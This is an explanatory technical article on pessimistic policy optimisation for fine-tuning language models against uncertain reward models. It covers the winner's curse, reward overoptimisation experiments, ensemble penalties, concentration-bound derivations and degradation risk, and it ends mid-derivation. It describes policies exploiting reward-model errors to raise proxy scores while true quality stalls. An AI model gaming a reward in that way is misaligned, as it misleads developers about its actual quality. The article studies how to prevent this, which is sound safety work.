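# Pessimistic Policy Optimisation under Reward Uncertainty

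## What goes wrong when a policy is trained on an uncertain reward?

Pessimistic policy optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on reward estimates that may be wrong. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes errors, and training tends to favour answers whose scores are mistakenly high. Pessimistic methods counter this by lowering scores where they are uncertain.

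### From preferences to a policy

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, called a policy and written π(y | x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reward training, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on example answers written by people. Ideal answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate. It is easier to show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second response.

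The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has an unseen true reward r*(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)]))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its word-predicting final layer with one that outputs a single number, and training the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The network's output, R(x, y), is the reward estimate.

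The last stage adjusts the policy to solve

maximise over π:  E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, with responses drawn from π; it is zero when the policies coincide. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

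This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_R), where

π_R(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_R. So the best policy reweights the reference: each response keeps its old probability times exp(R/β), up to normalisation. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) only approximate it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to train the policy straight from preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

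Because R appears in an exponent, errors in R change the odds between responses exponentially. Overestimating one response's reward by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by about 7 when β = 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Preferences also don't determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so adding any constant f(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt fits the data equally well. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal policy does not change either, since the factor exp(f(x)/β) cancels against Z(x). The constant is harmless with one reward model, but with several, two models can agree on every comparison and still score every response five points apart. A measure of disagreement based on raw scores would count those five points as uncertainty. Researchers remove the offset by centring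 the scores or by building the centring into training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that output uncertainty estimates, penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls all the models towards a common zero.

For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can often replace the learned reward, and much recent training uses one. Liu and colleagues regard these verifiable rewards as a complement to preference-based training. Checking a proof or running a program does not measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

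### Why the top score is usually too high

The reward estimate is the true reward plus an error, R = r* + ε. If a prompt has 100 candidate responses, all with true reward 0, and the errors are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then each score is unbiased, but the highest score averages about 2.5. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response still receives a true reward of 0. The highest score averages about 1.5 with 10 candidates and about 3.2 with 1,000. For large n, it grows like √(2 log n), which has no upper limit.

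Policy training makes the same selection more softly. If a prompt has very many equally good responses and the errors are Gaussian with variance s², the exact solution above raises the average estimated reward by s²/β. With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the estimate rises by 2 points while the true reward stays the same.

A policy trained on an uncertain reward tends to select responses whose reward is overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Smith and Winkler described it in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it arises even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. According to Liu and colleagues, the important quantity is the gap in true quality at the response that optimisation selects, which average accuracy does not measure.

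When true rewards vary, part of a high score is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the case where the true reward is Gaussian and the error is independent and Gaussian. The expected true reward rises by Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(ε)) for each unit of gain in the estimate, so if the two variances are equal, only half of any gain is real on average. Optimising the estimate does no damage in this case, because expected true reward still rises whenever the estimate does.

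Errors do damage when they are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose again that there are 100 responses. Fifty resemble the training data and have a true reward of 1, with an error standard deviation of 0.1. The other fifty are unlike anything in the data and have a true reward of 0, with an error standard deviation of 1. The highest score averages about 1.2 among the familiar responses and about 2.2 among the unfamiliar ones. Choosing the response with the highest score therefore selects an unfamiliar one more than 99% of the time, and the average true reward is close to 0, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random.

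Fine-tuning tends to produce this unevenness. Annotators compare responses from an earlier policy, and as training changes the policy, it generates text that was rare or absent in those comparisons. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

More comparisons reduce some of these errors but not all. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with unlimited data in which the predicted improvement is still spurious and can be arbitrarily large. Because the model family in that case cannot represent the truth, its estimates are too high for some inputs, and optimisation favours those inputs even if the average bias is zero.

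### The overoptimisation experiments

Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the estimated reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues first measured it systematically in language models in October 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3-era policies against the proxies. They used PPO, mostly with no KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

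The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed s(a − b·s) for best-of-n and s(a − b·log s) for reinforcement learning, where s is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at s = a/(2b). The best-of-n formula was chosen using runs up to n = 1,000 and held when tested at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation and overoptimised about as much.

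Independent Gaussian error cannot produce a curve that turns downward, as the variance-share formula shows. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline to the proxy failing on responses outside its training distribution. They acknowledged that their experiment omits any difference between a reward model's labels and what people want, because the gold model is a language model of the same kind as the proxies.

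They found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat rewards as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s and ask how much any policy could gain over the reference with M comparisons and a KL budget B. The answer is at most

s · √(2 · min(B, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two halves. Moving B nats (the unit of KL divergence) away from a policy that knows nothing of the rewards can raise a Gaussian reward by at most s√(2B). And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so no policy can do better than choosing the best relevant one among those. The second half holds for every use of the data, pessimistic ones included, within a model where a comparison carries no information about responses outside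 it.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely tracked √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The difference between the first two was clearer for the larger proxies. These results suggest that more data raises the peak slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Reaching the peak also requires stopping at the right moment, which Aouad and colleagues identified using a gold model that isn't available in ordinary training.

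### Limited data and divided opinion

A reward can be uncertain because the reward model has seen too few comparisons. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the right kind would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements themselves, which remains however many one collects. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that there is one fixed true reward and that all the randomness is in the annotators' choices. Under that assumption, any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic.

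However, people's disagreements do not look much like random errors in judging a shared truth. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these pairs, the most common cause was disagreement over length, as with two answers of 356 and 53 words to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Errors in a response played a part in only 14% and 24% of sampled cases, respectively. Standard reward models scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which everyone agreed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the underlying problem hidden context, meaning information that affected an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input.

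This limits what disagreement between reward models can reveal. Models trained on the same majority votes may agree about a response that nearly half of readers dislike, and more data of the same kind will only make them agree more closely. A penalty for scarce data also does not determine whether r* should represent the average person, a particular group or some compromise.

### Pessimism and the three ensemble rules

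Pessimism means acting on a deliberately low estimate of the reward where the estimate is uncertain. Its basic form is the lower confidence bound,

R_low(x, y) = R(x, y) − κ · u(x, y)

where u is the standard error of the estimate and κ sets the degree of caution. If the error is Gaussian, κ = 1.64 puts the truth above the bound with 95% probability for any one response chosen in advance. In the example with fifty familiar and fifty unfamiliar responses, κ = 2 lowers the best familiar score to about 1.0 and the best unfamiliar one to about 0.2, and the selection now falls on a familiar response about 94% of the time. In the earlier example, where all hundred errors had the same spread, the penalty achieves nothing. It subtracts the same amount from every response, and a constant per prompt leaves the policy unchanged. Pessimism can help only where uncertainty differs between responses.

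The most common source of the standard error is a reward-model ensemble, which is a set of K reward models trained for the same task. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Gopalan, 2024) showed with ten such models that their scores can differ noticeably on the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_K into one reward. The table applies them to two invented responses. Five models give response A the scores 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and response B the scores 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

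| Rule | Combined reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the K scores | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Worst-case (WCO) | lowest of the K scores | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Variance penalty (UWO), λ = 0.5 | average − λ × variance | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The mean favours B largely because one model scores it highly, so Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as conservative. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's overestimate but does not remove it. The worst-case rule overrates a response only if every model does, but it ignores every score except the lowest. The variance penalty falls between the two and requires choosing a weight, λ.

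The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to check whether its high estimate is accurate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) connects the ensemble rules to that work.

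## How does a concentration inequality become a penalty on uncertain rewards?

In the lower confidence bound, κ = 1.64 gives 95% confidence for a single response that someone chose before seeing its score. In fine-tuning, however, the policy spreads its probability over many responses, whose errors can cancel or add up, and training uses the scores to choose the policy. Concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that a random quantity lies far from its mean, can handle both differences. Spreading probability over many responses only requires a formula for the error of a weighted sum, but choosing the policy from the scores requires a larger κ, sometimes so large that the bound becomes useless.

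### The bound for one fixed policy

Suppose there are N prompt-response pairs. Let r* be the vector of their true rewards and R the vector of their estimated rewards. A policy π is also a vector, whose entry for each pair is the probability of drawing the prompt and then giving the response, so its expected estimated reward is the dot product R·π. Let d = π − π_ref, where π_ref is the reference policy. The true gain over the reference policy is r*·d, and the estimated gain is R·d.

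Assume that R is Gaussian with mean r* and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each pair's error, and the other entries record how the errors move together. The estimated gain is then a single Gaussian number with mean r*·d and standard deviation

‖d‖_Σ = √(dᵀΣd)

which is called the Σ-norm of d. For a standard Gaussian variable Z, applying Markov's inequality to exp(tZ) gives

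P(Z > t) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(t²) = exp(t²/2 − t²) = exp(−t²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives t = √(2 ln(1/δ)). So for a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

r*·d ≥ R·d − √(2 ln(1/δ)) · ‖d‖_Σ

At δ = 5% the multiplier is 2.45, compared with the exact Gaussian value of 1.64. The looser value has a simple formula, and the argument behind it also works for some non-Gaussian errors.

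Suppose a prompt has two responses with estimated rewards of 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each half the time, and a new policy always gives the first. Then d = (0.5, −0.5) and the estimated gain is 1. If the errors in the two estimates are independent with standard deviation 0.2, the Σ-norm is 0.14 and the true gain is at least 0.65 with 95% probability. If the standard deviation is 1, the Σ-norm is 0.71 and the lower bound is −0.73, so the estimates do not establish that the new policy is better.

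The entries of d for each prompt sum to zero, so the harmless per-prompt offsets between reward models also drop out of the Σ-norm, but only if Σ includes the correlations they create. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan assume independent errors, which makes Σ diagonal, so offsets in raw ensemble scores would increase the penalty.

### Why the bound fails for a policy chosen from the scores

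In the earlier example, 100 responses have true reward 0 and independent errors of standard deviation 1. Suppose the reference policy chooses among them at random. A policy that always gives response number 17 has a true gain of 0, and its estimated gain exceeds 2.45 standard errors only 0.7% of the time, well below the 5% failure rate that the bound allows. The policy that always gives the highest-scoring response also has a true gain of 0, but its estimated gain exceeds 2.45 standard errors about 51% of the time, so the bound fails far more often than it should.

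The cause is the winner's curse. Seldin (2025) notes in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that data give an unbiased estimate for a rule fixed in advance, but not for a rule chosen using the same data.

The remedy is to require the bound to hold for all policies at once. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

r*·d ≥ R·d − κ · ‖d‖_Σ  for every policy under consideration

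A uniform bound holds simultaneously for every policy it covers, so it also holds for whichever of them training selects, however training uses R. The size of κ depends on how many different policies the bound has to cover.

### How large κ has to be

If the M candidate policies are fixed before anyone sees R, a union bound is enough. The probability that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each candidate's bound fails with probability δ/M, the chance of any failure is at most δ. This gives κ = √(2 ln(M/δ)), which grows very slowly with M. The union bound would suit a developer who has already trained 100 policies on other data and uses R only to choose among them. It is too cautious when similar candidates are overestimated together, as they tend to be. Seldin therefore distinguishes the richness of a set of candidates from their number.

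Training searches a continuous range of policies, so M is infinite and κ has to come from the structure of the reward model. Its last layer usually computes a weighted sum of p features of the text. If only those weights are uncertain, the whole error vector depends on p random numbers. Write the features as an N × p matrix Φ and the weights' error as C^½ζ, where C is its covariance and ζ is a vector of p independent standard Gaussians. Then Σ = ΦCΦᵀ, and for every d

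(R − r*)·d = ζ · (C^½Φᵀd) ≤ ‖ζ‖ · ‖d‖_Σ

By Cauchy-Schwarz, the dot product of ζ and C^½Φᵀd is at most ‖ζ‖ times the length of C^½Φᵀd, which equals ‖d‖_Σ. A bound on the random length ‖ζ‖ therefore bounds the error for all policies simultaneously. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) includes a short proof of the standard bound on ‖ζ‖. The mean of ‖ζ‖² is p, so the mean of ‖ζ‖ is at most √p. Moving ζ by some distance changes its length by no more than that distance, and a function with this property exceeds its mean by t with probability at most exp(−t²/2). Setting this probability bound to δ gives κ = √p + √(2 ln(1/δ)).

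If the reward has no structure, it is a table of N unrelated entries, one per pair, each with its own independent error. N then replaces p.

| What the bound must cover | κ | Value at δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | √(2 ln(1/δ)) | 2.4 |
| 100 candidate policies | √(2 ln(M/δ)) | 3.9 |
| 1 million candidate policies | √(2 ln(M/δ)) | 5.8 |
| All policies, 10 features | √p + √(2 ln(1/δ)) | 5.6 |
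| All policies, 4,096 features | √p + √(2 ln(1/δ)) | 66.4 |
| All policies, table of 1 million entries | √N + √(2 ln(1/δ)) | 1,002 |

A width of 4,096 is common in models with about 8 billion parameters. A sharper inequality could not remove the √p, because the length of ζ is close to √p for large p. If policies can move in every feature direction, the estimates always overstate some policy's gain by about √p standard errors.

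Collecting more data leaves κ unchanged but shrinks Σ. In an ordinary linear regression with n observations, the variances fall as 1/n and the penalty as √(p/n). This calculation assumes that earlier results did not influence which responses were labelled. Developers violate that assumption when they repeatedly collect comparisons on the current policy's answers. *Spectral bandits* (2026) restates a 2011 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues that remains valid in such cases, for every input and at every point in the data collection. Its multiplier depends on the log-determinant of the accumulated data and, for ordinary features, grows roughly like √(p ln n), plus a constant for the bias from regularisation.

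The table version stops being useful when N counts all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so κ is about 10²³⁵. If a policy moves its probability evenly onto k responses whose errors have standard deviation σ, the penalty is roughly σ√(N/k), which is a reasonable size only if k is a sizeable share of N. For any policy that writes coherent text, k is far smaller than that. The bound still holds, but the penalty is so large that maximising the bound would rule out every useful change.

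Bounding each response's error separately gives a much smaller multiplier. By a union bound over the N entries, all errors lie within κ standard deviations at once with probability at least 1 − δ if κ = √(2 ln(N/δ)), which is about 47 even for 10⁴⁷⁰ texts. The penalty becomes κ times the sum of σᵢ|dᵢ|, so errors no longer partly cancel. This penalty is still too strict, because in an unstructured table σ for an unlabelled text is as large as the spread of the rewards themselves, and subtracting dozens of such standard deviations rules the text out. A workable κ requires either assuming that related texts have related errors or treating κ as a tuning parameter and giving up the 1 − δ guarantee.

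### What maximising the bound guarantees

Let L(d) = R·d − κ‖d‖_Σ be the penalised gain, and let d̂ be the change that maximises it over all policies. Assume the uniform bound holds, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

The chosen policy is then no worse than the reference. Keeping the reference policy means d = 0, and L(0) = 0, so

r*·d̂ ≥ L(d̂) ≥ L(0) = 0

Any policy with a non-negative penalised gain has the same guarantee, which matters because training only approximates the maximum. The guarantee also holds if we add a KL penalty. The KL term is zero at the reference, so the maximiser d̂ of L − β·KL satisfies L(d̂) ≥ β·KL, and its true gain is at least β times its KL divergence.

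The maximum also cannot fall far behind a good alternative. For any rival policy with change d′,

r*·d̂ ≥ L(d̂) ≥ L(d′) = R·d′ − κ‖d′‖_Σ ≥ r*·d′ − 2κ‖d′‖_Σ

The last step uses the bound in the other direction, so that R·d′ is not too far below r*·d′. Cauchy-Schwarz covers both signs, so the values of κ for features and tables stay the same; for M candidates, a two-sided bound is enough. The loss is therefore at most 2κ times the rival's Σ-norm. This bound does not depend on the errors of any other policy, even those with highly uncertain rewards, so guarantees can be stated in terms of how well the data cover one good policy. If the rival is fixed in advance, such as the truly best policy, the last step needs only the fixed-policy multiplier. With 4,096 features, this reduces the factor multiplying the Σ-norm from about 133 to about 69.

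Neither result guarantees an improvement. Doubling d doubles both the estimated gain and the penalty, so L(2d) = 2L(d). If L is negative in every direction, the best choice is to stay at the reference. If L is positive in some direction, the maximum is as far from the reference as the constraints allow, and at least one response there has probability zero, unless a KL penalty or another limit keeps the policy closer. Uncertainty thus determines whether to change the policy and in which direction, but does not by itself favour small changes.

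The guarantee also depends on penalising the uncertainty of the difference between two policies. A simpler rule subtracts κσ from each response's estimated reward and maximises the average. Suppose the reference policy always gives response A, which has true and estimated reward 1 and a standard error of 1, while response B has true and estimated reward 0.2 and no error. With κ = 2, A's penalised reward is −1 and B's is 0.2, so the simpler rule switches to B and loses 0.8. Maximising L keeps A, because the estimated gain from switching is negative. The simpler rule can lose up to 2κ times the reference policy's average standard error, even when every confidence interval is correct.

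### The worst reward in an ellipsoid

The same penalty follows from a worst-case argument with no probabilities. Suppose the true reward could be any vector r in the ellipsoid

‖r − R‖_{Σ⁻¹} ≤ κ

which is centred on the estimate and extends furthest in the most uncertain directions. Every such r has the form R + Σ^½u for some u of length at most κ. The gain is then

r·d = R·d + u·(Σ^½d) ≥ R·d − κ‖d‖_Σ

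with equality when u points directly against Σ^½d. So the lowest gain in the ellipsoid is exactly L(d), and maximising L means choosing the policy whose worst case is best.

This calculation is well known in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must work despite uncertain inputs. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) traces ellipsoidal uncertainty sets to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and to El Ghaoui and colleagues, and interprets the ellipsoid's size as a budget of uncertainty that the decision-maker sets. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) uses the same Cauchy-Schwarz step to replace a worst case with a nominal value and a norm. The result is a second-order cone problem, which is convex and which standard solvers handle well. This convexity applies when the policy is a table of probabilities, but is lost when a neural network computes the probabilities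 and its weights are the variables.

The reward vector that attains the minimum is R − κΣd/‖d‖_Σ. If the errors are independent, this vector lowers the reward of each response the policy has made more likely and raises the reward of each one it has made less likely, in proportion to the variance and the size of the change in probability. In the earlier example with scores of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the worst-case rewards at κ = 2.45 are about 1.3 and 2.7, which reverses the order of the two responses. The penalty for a response therefore depends on the policy, whereas the ensemble rules give each response one fixed reduced score.

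The bound for a particular policy can hold even when the ellipsoid does not contain the true reward r*. With ten features and κ = 1.64, the ellipsoid contains r* only about 1% of the time, but the bound for any one policy fixed in advance holds 95% of the time. The √p comes from requiring the ellipsoid to contain r*, which makes the bound hold in every direction at once.

### An error in a published theorem

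Theorem 2.2 of Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) states this penalty as a lower bound for language-model fine-tuning. In the notation used here, it asserts that for any κ > 0,

max over d of (R·d − κ‖d‖_Σ) ≤ max over d of r*·d

with probability at least 1 − exp(−N/κ²). Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, repeat the theorem and its proof, with each entry of d ranging from −2 to 2.

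The theorem's stated failure probability, exp(−N/κ²), is wrong. It rises towards 1 as κ grows, even though a larger κ lowers the left-hand side and makes the inequality easier to satisfy. The proof bounds the length of the standardised error by √(N ln(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ and then applies Cauchy-Schwarz. Setting κ equal to this bound gives δ = exp(−κ²/N), so the fraction in the theorem's exponent is upside down.

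Suppose r* = 0, N = 10 and κ = 1. The theorem gives a probability of over 99.99% that the inequality holds, but the actual probability is about 0.02%. Every true gain is 0, so the inequality holds only if no d has an estimated gain of more than one standard error. This requires the vector of ten standardised errors to have a length of at most 1, and its length is usually about 3. Restricting d to differences between policies, whose entries sum to zero, raises the probability only to about 0.06%.

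Inverting the fraction does not fully repair the theorem, because the bound on the length also fails in some cases. With N = 1 and κ = 2, it limits the failure probability to exp(−4), or 1.8%, but a Gaussian variable lies more than two standard deviations from its mean 4.6% of the time. The bound holds when N is at least 2 and δ is at most 5%, but it can be loose. At N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, it gives κ = 54.7, compared with 34.1 from the standard bound.

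Using the standard bound on ‖ζ‖ repairs the argument. For κ > √N, the inequality holds with probability at least

1 − exp(−(κ − √N)²/2)

and for smaller κ this bound promises nothing. At N = 10, 95% confidence requires κ = 5.6.

The theorem is also weaker than what its proof establishes. It compares the highest penalised gain with the highest true gain that any policy could achieve, which does not show that the policy chosen by the penalty is any good. The proof bounds the error for each d separately, and the no-worse-than-reference guarantee follows from that stronger result. The mistake does not affect the paper's comparison between variance-aware and ordinary trust regions, because the proof of that comparison does not use Theorem 2.2. The October 2026 version of Banerjee and Gopalan's work uses a different argument, which starts from the probability that the trained policy is no better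 than the reference.

### When the variance is itself an estimate

So far we have assumed that Σ is known. In practice it is estimated from data, often from the spread of a few reward models' scores, and a small sample can have a small spread by chance. If the models' scores were independent and Gaussian, centred on the true reward, Student's t-distribution would give the exact correction, raising the one-sided 95% multiplier from 1.64 to 2.13 for five models and 1.83 for ten.

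Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derive a correction that does not assume Gaussian errors. Suppose people rate n independent answers from a policy on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the sample mean. This margin is the same for every policy, so subtracting it does not change their ranking. Bennett's inequality replaces it with

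√(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n)

where V is the true variance of the ratings. The margin is now smaller for consistent policies, but nobody can observe V. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V_n instead:

true mean ≥ sample mean − √(2V_n ln(2/δ)/n) − 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The proof combines Bennett's inequality with a bound on how far √V_n can fall below √V. The last term covers the risk that the sample missed rare bad outcomes and therefore understates the variance. With 1,000 ratings and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's margin is 0.039. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017 when the sample variance is 0.01 but 0.052 when it is 0.25, so it is smaller than Hoeffding's only if the ratings are fairly consistent. For a choice among M policies, a union bound replaces 2/δ with 2M/δ.

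The last term is large for small ensembles. With five scores between 0 and 1, it equals 2.15 at δ = 5%, so the bound is vacuous even if all five models agree perfectly. The term is 0.96 with ten scores and falls below 0.1 only at about 88. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are also not independent measurements of r*. Seldin includes an exercise on constructing coin flips so dependent that their average never approaches the true mean. Copies of a single flip are an easy solution, and an ensemble whose members have all learned the same mistake has much the same problem. Adding members gives a more precise estimate of the average trained model's score, which can still be far from the true reward.

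Maurer and Pontil turned their bound into a selection rule called sample-variance penalisation. In terms of rewards, it chooses the candidate with the highest value of

sample mean − λ√(V_n/n)

The proof of the guarantee follows that of the rival bound above. The chosen candidate maximises a lower bound, and a second inequality controls the rival. The loss is at most of order √(V·ℓ/n) + ℓ/n, where V is the rival's variance and ℓ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the best candidate has no variance, the loss shrinks as 1/n.

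Two candidates show how sample-variance penalisation differs from choosing the highest sample mean. One always receives a rating of 0.5, and the other receives 0 or 1 with a true mean slightly below 0.5. If that mean is 0.45 and each candidate has 100 ratings, the noisy candidate has the higher sample mean about 13% of the time, but sample-variance penalisation with λ = 2.5 chooses it less than 0.1% of the time. The loss from choosing by sample mean shrinks only as 1/√n when the gap between the true means is the worst possible for each number of ratings n.

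The penalty hurts when the noisy candidate is the better one. If its true mean is 0.55, the penalised rule still rejects it about 93% of the time, compared with about 18% when selecting by sample mean. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that their method does worse when better options have larger variances, though they consider this situation somewhat unnatural. In their simulation, with 500 candidates, 10 to 500 observations and 10,000 randomly generated problems, the penalised rule consistently did better, but the gain was small relative to the best candidate's loss of about 0.25. They warn that the penalty can make a convex problem non-convex, and so harder to optimise.

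Both the Gaussian derivation and the empirical Bernstein bound give a penalty based on the standard deviation, whereas the UWO ensemble rule subtracts a multiple of the variance. If every score doubles, a standard-deviation penalty doubles and the choice stays the same, but a variance penalty quadruples. A λ tuned for one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another with a different scale.

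### Errors that are not Gaussian

The √p form survives for any sub-Gaussian error, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in a precise sense. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, prove that such errors satisfy the same tail bound as Gaussian ones, with the same constants:

‖ζ‖² ≤ p + 2√(p ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten features and δ = 5%, this gives κ = 5.2, slightly below the 5.6 in the table. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) has a version that gives 5.0. The exact value for Gaussian errors is 4.3, so allowing all sub-Gaussian errors costs little.

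Bounded errors with mean zero are sub-Gaussian, with a scale set by their range. An error confined to an interval of width w behaves at worst like a Gaussian with standard deviation w/2, and w/2 has to go into Σ even if the actual standard deviation is far smaller. Bennett's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound remove most of this excess, but they include the extra term in 1/n.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are very large more often than sub-Gaussian errors, change κ far more. If only the mean and covariance are known, the main tool is Chebyshev's inequality. *A framework of distributionally robust possibilistic optimization* (2022) uses it to construct intervals around uncertain coefficients, and also constructs an ellipsoid from the covariance. For one fixed policy, Chebyshev gives κ = 1/√δ, which is 4.5 at δ = 5% and 32 at δ = 0.1%. The sub-Gaussian formula gives only 3.7 at δ =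 0.1%. For M candidates, the union bound gives κ = √(M/δ), so 100 candidates at δ = 5% require κ = 45, compared with 3.9 under the sub-Gaussian formula. For p features, applying Markov's inequality to ‖ζ‖² gives κ = √(p/δ), which is 14 for ten features at δ = 5%.

When the raw ratings are available, a different estimator can restore the logarithmic dependence on δ. One option is to split the ratings into groups and take the median of the group averages, so that a few extreme values cannot dominate. None of these corrections helps if the errors have a nonzero mean. If the reward model overrates a style of answer by b on average, the true gain from moving towards that style is lower than the estimate by b times the probability moved. This shortfall stays the same as n grows, while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

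## Which form of caution makes a worse policy least likely?

The penalty κ‖d‖_Σ limits how much a trained policy can lose. A developer might ask the simpler question of how likely training on an uncertain reward is to produce a policy no better than the reference. This probability, P(r*·d ≤ 0), is the degradation risk, taken over the possible errors in the reward estimate R. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) ask which limit on the change d makes this risk smallest. In the October 2026 version, they conclude that it is a limit weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the reward errors.

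They compare trust regions of the form

½ dᵀHd ≤ ε

where ε sets the size of the region and the positive definite matrix H sets its shape. Training maximises R·d inside the region. If H is the identity matrix, a given change in probability costs the same for every response. If H is diagonal and contains the reciprocals of the reference probabilities, the left-hand side approximates the KL divergence for small changes. Choosing H = Σ makes changes expensive where the reward errors are large.

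### The half-space argument

The proof needs the trust region to be small, in the sense that 2ε < λ_min(H)·q², where λ_min(H) is the smallest eigenvalue of H and q is the smallest reference probability of any prompt-response pair. No permitted change can then push a probability down to zero. The only other constraint is that the entries of d sum to zero for each prompt, and the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

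R − n = βHd

where n takes a single value for all responses to the same prompt and β is a positive number that depends on R and ε. Solving for d gives d = (1/β)·P_H R, where P_H is a symmetric matrix that depends only on H. The true gain is therefore

r*·d = (1/β) · r*·(P_H R) = (1/β) · R·v,  with v = P_H r*

The vector v is the direction the update would take if the estimates were exact, so it does not depend on the errors. Training fails to improve the policy exactly when R·v ≤ 0. The values of R that lead to failure therefore fill a half-space whose flat boundary is fixed before R is drawn.

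Since β is positive, it cannot change the sign of the gain, and neither can ε. Halving the step halves the gain or loss but does not change the degradation risk. A smaller trust region of the same shape is therefore no safer by this measure, as long as both regions are small enough for the proof to apply.

With Gaussian errors, R·v is a single Gaussian number with mean r*·v and standard deviation ‖v‖_Σ. This gives the closed form

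degradation risk = Φ(−r*·v / ‖v‖_Σ)

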